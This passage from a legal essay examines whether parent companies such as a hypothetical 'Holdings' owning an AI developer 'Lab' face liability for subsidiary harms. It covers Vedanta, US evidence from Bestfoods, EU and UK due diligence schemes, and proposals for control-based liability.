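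The objection is strongest when the parent knows something the subsidiary doesn't. If Holdings employs the group's only experts on AI agents, Lab's models may become more dangerous when those experts stop reviewing them. But the public loses nothing from the end of Holdings' audits if they consisted of an annual questionnaire that nobody read.

A few weeks after *Vedanta*, BSR anticipated that companies might want to supervise their subsidiaries less, and advised them not to. It argued that a neglected subsidiary may perform badly or run into legal trouble of its own, at a cost far greater than the risk the parent was trying to avoid. It also thought that a parent that had made a serious effort would look better in court than one that had ignored the problem. BSR advises companies on this kind of work, so it benefits if they continue it, but its commercial point is sound. If Lab poisons a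 town, Holdings' shares in Lab may become worthless even if no court finds that Holdings owed anyone a duty.

That incentive stops growing once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt Lab, because Holdings loses the same investment whether 200 people are ill or 200,000. The public would most want Holdings to care about that difference in a catastrophic AI accident. BSR's point about looking better in court also applies only to a parent that owes a duty, since a parent without one doesn't have to show that it was careful.

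#### Whether companies changed after 2019

Lawyers have told companies to review their policies. Daniel Wilmot of the law firm Stewarts wrote after *Okpabi* that the claims against Unilever, Shell and Vedanta had "focused minds" among senior executives and their lawyers. But neither Ashurst nor Clifford Chance names a parent that reduced its oversight because of these cases, and neither simply tells companies to reduce it. Clifford Chance wants parents to keep "meaningful assurance" about risks in the group while preserving the legal separation between companies.

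Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of companies' policies before and after *Vedanta*. Such a comparison would be difficult to do well, because new reporting laws were leading companies to write more about their subsidiaries during the same years, and because a parent could halve its team of auditors without changing its written policy.

Better evidence from the United States mostly points the other way. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied what happened after *Bestfoods* gave some parents more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. This suggests that protecting parents from liability makes their subsidiaries more dangerous.

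The result could also fit the incentive argument. *Bestfoods* left a parent liable if it operated the plant itself, so some parents may have become less involved in their plants to avoid that liability. On either reading, a parent's legal position seems to affect how much its subsidiary pollutes. The study cannot show how English parents reacted to *Vedanta*, which increased their exposure to liability instead of reducing it.

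### Laws that require parents to look for risks

A legislature can reduce companies' incentive to supervise less by making oversight compulsory. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for and address human rights and environmental harm in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains.

Article 29(1) of the directive required member states to let victims sue companies that broke these obligations, but a revision that took effect in March 2026 deleted it. Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains that claimants will have to rely mainly on each country's own law, and that fines will be capped at 3% of worldwide turnover. Clifford Chance (2026) adds that the revision also dropped a requirement to review how well the rules on civil liability worked. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead,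 Long Live the King*, urges member states to create a right to sue anyway. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), American business groups say even the weaker version threatens the US economy and American sovereignty.

Britain has no equivalent law yet. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for compulsory due diligence and a right to sue, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. On 4 November 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds (2026), announced in *Responsible Business Conduct* that the government would legislate to require large businesses to identify, assess and address risks of human rights abuse and labour exploitation. He proposed a regulator with power to take goods made with forced labour off the market, but did not mention a right for victims to sue. The Corporate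 Justice Coalition (2026), a group of campaign organisations, welcomed the plan but questioned whether victims would get real access to justice, and objected that the plan left out the environment.

The coalition prefers its own draft law, which Baroness Young introduced in the House of Lords in June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the bill would impose civil liability for failing to prevent harm anywhere in a company's value chain, and fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Bills that individual members introduce without government support seldom become law. The table compares the three schemes, using the EU thresholds in DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*.

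| Scheme | Companies covered | Could victims sue under it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover; others with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Only if national law allows it | Companies must comply from 26 July 2029 |
| UK government plan | UK companies with over £350 million in worldwide turnover; others with over £350 million in UK turnover | Not mentioned | Announced, with no date for legislation |
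| Baroness Young's bill | Companies with at least £36 million in worldwide turnover | Yes | Introduced in the Lords |

None of these schemes is mainly about AI. Alphabet and Meta earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, but a duty to look for human rights abuses would not necessarily make them test a model for dangerous capabilities. The frontier AI laws come closer to requiring such tests, although they mostly apply to the company that develops the model.

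Even without a new right to sue, compulsory due diligence could help claimants. *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail* (Law360) reports lawyers' view that the British plan could leave a record of what companies knew and how they responded. Suppose a similar law made Holdings assess the risks of Lab's models every year. Holdings could no longer avoid learning about the alarm fault by staying out of Lab's affairs, and its assessment would show when it found out. But knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to protect strangers, so the residents would still have to show what Holdings did with that knowledge or what it had undertaken to do.

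### Liability based on the power to control

A more radical answer to the incentive argument is to make the parent liable because it could have controlled the subsidiary, whether or not it did. Holdings would then gain nothing by disbanding its safety committee.

In *Liability of Corporate Groups and Networks* (2018), Christian Witting argues for wider liability within corporate groups, with particular concern for people who suffer personal injury. Limited liability is easiest to defend for small investors, who can't monitor a company day to day. A parent company can monitor its subsidiary, and it also decides how much money to leave there. A bank that lends to Lab can protect itself by charging more interest or asking Holdings for a guarantee. The residents couldn't negotiate such protection because they never chose to deal with Lab.

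According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), scholars who think companies should serve everyone they affect and scholars who see them mainly as a set of contracts both doubt that limited liability is justified inside a corporate group. The post calls this a "rare convergence" and recommends replacing the courts' case-by-case approach with a two-tier system of liability.

Courts might also partly address this without legislation. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) applies a theory, endorsed by the High Court of Australia, that a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. A group can operate as one system, which may show what the parent intended. If Holdings arranged for bad test results never to reach its directors, that arrangement would itself be evidence against it. The theory would be more useful where a claimant must prove knowledge or intention than in ordinary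 negligence, where it is enough that Holdings should have known.

A rule based on the power to control could make a parent pay for any wrong its subsidiary commits, or it could only require the parent to supervise the subsidiary with reasonable care. Under a duty to supervise, the residents would no longer have to prove that Holdings had intervened or promised anything, but they would still have to prove that it was careless and that better supervision would have kept them from falling ill. Under full liability they would not have to prove either, but Holdings would have to pay even if it had done everything a good parent could do. Full liability would also remove much of the protection that corporate shareholders have under *Salomon*, so it would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament.

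Companies would adapt to either rule. A parent liable for every subsidiary it controlled might sell its riskiest business, or keep 49% and let someone else hold the rest. The rule's reach would then depend heavily on how it defined control. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group's board with a minority of the shares, so the rule would cover it if control meant the power to choose the board, but not if it meant majority ownership.
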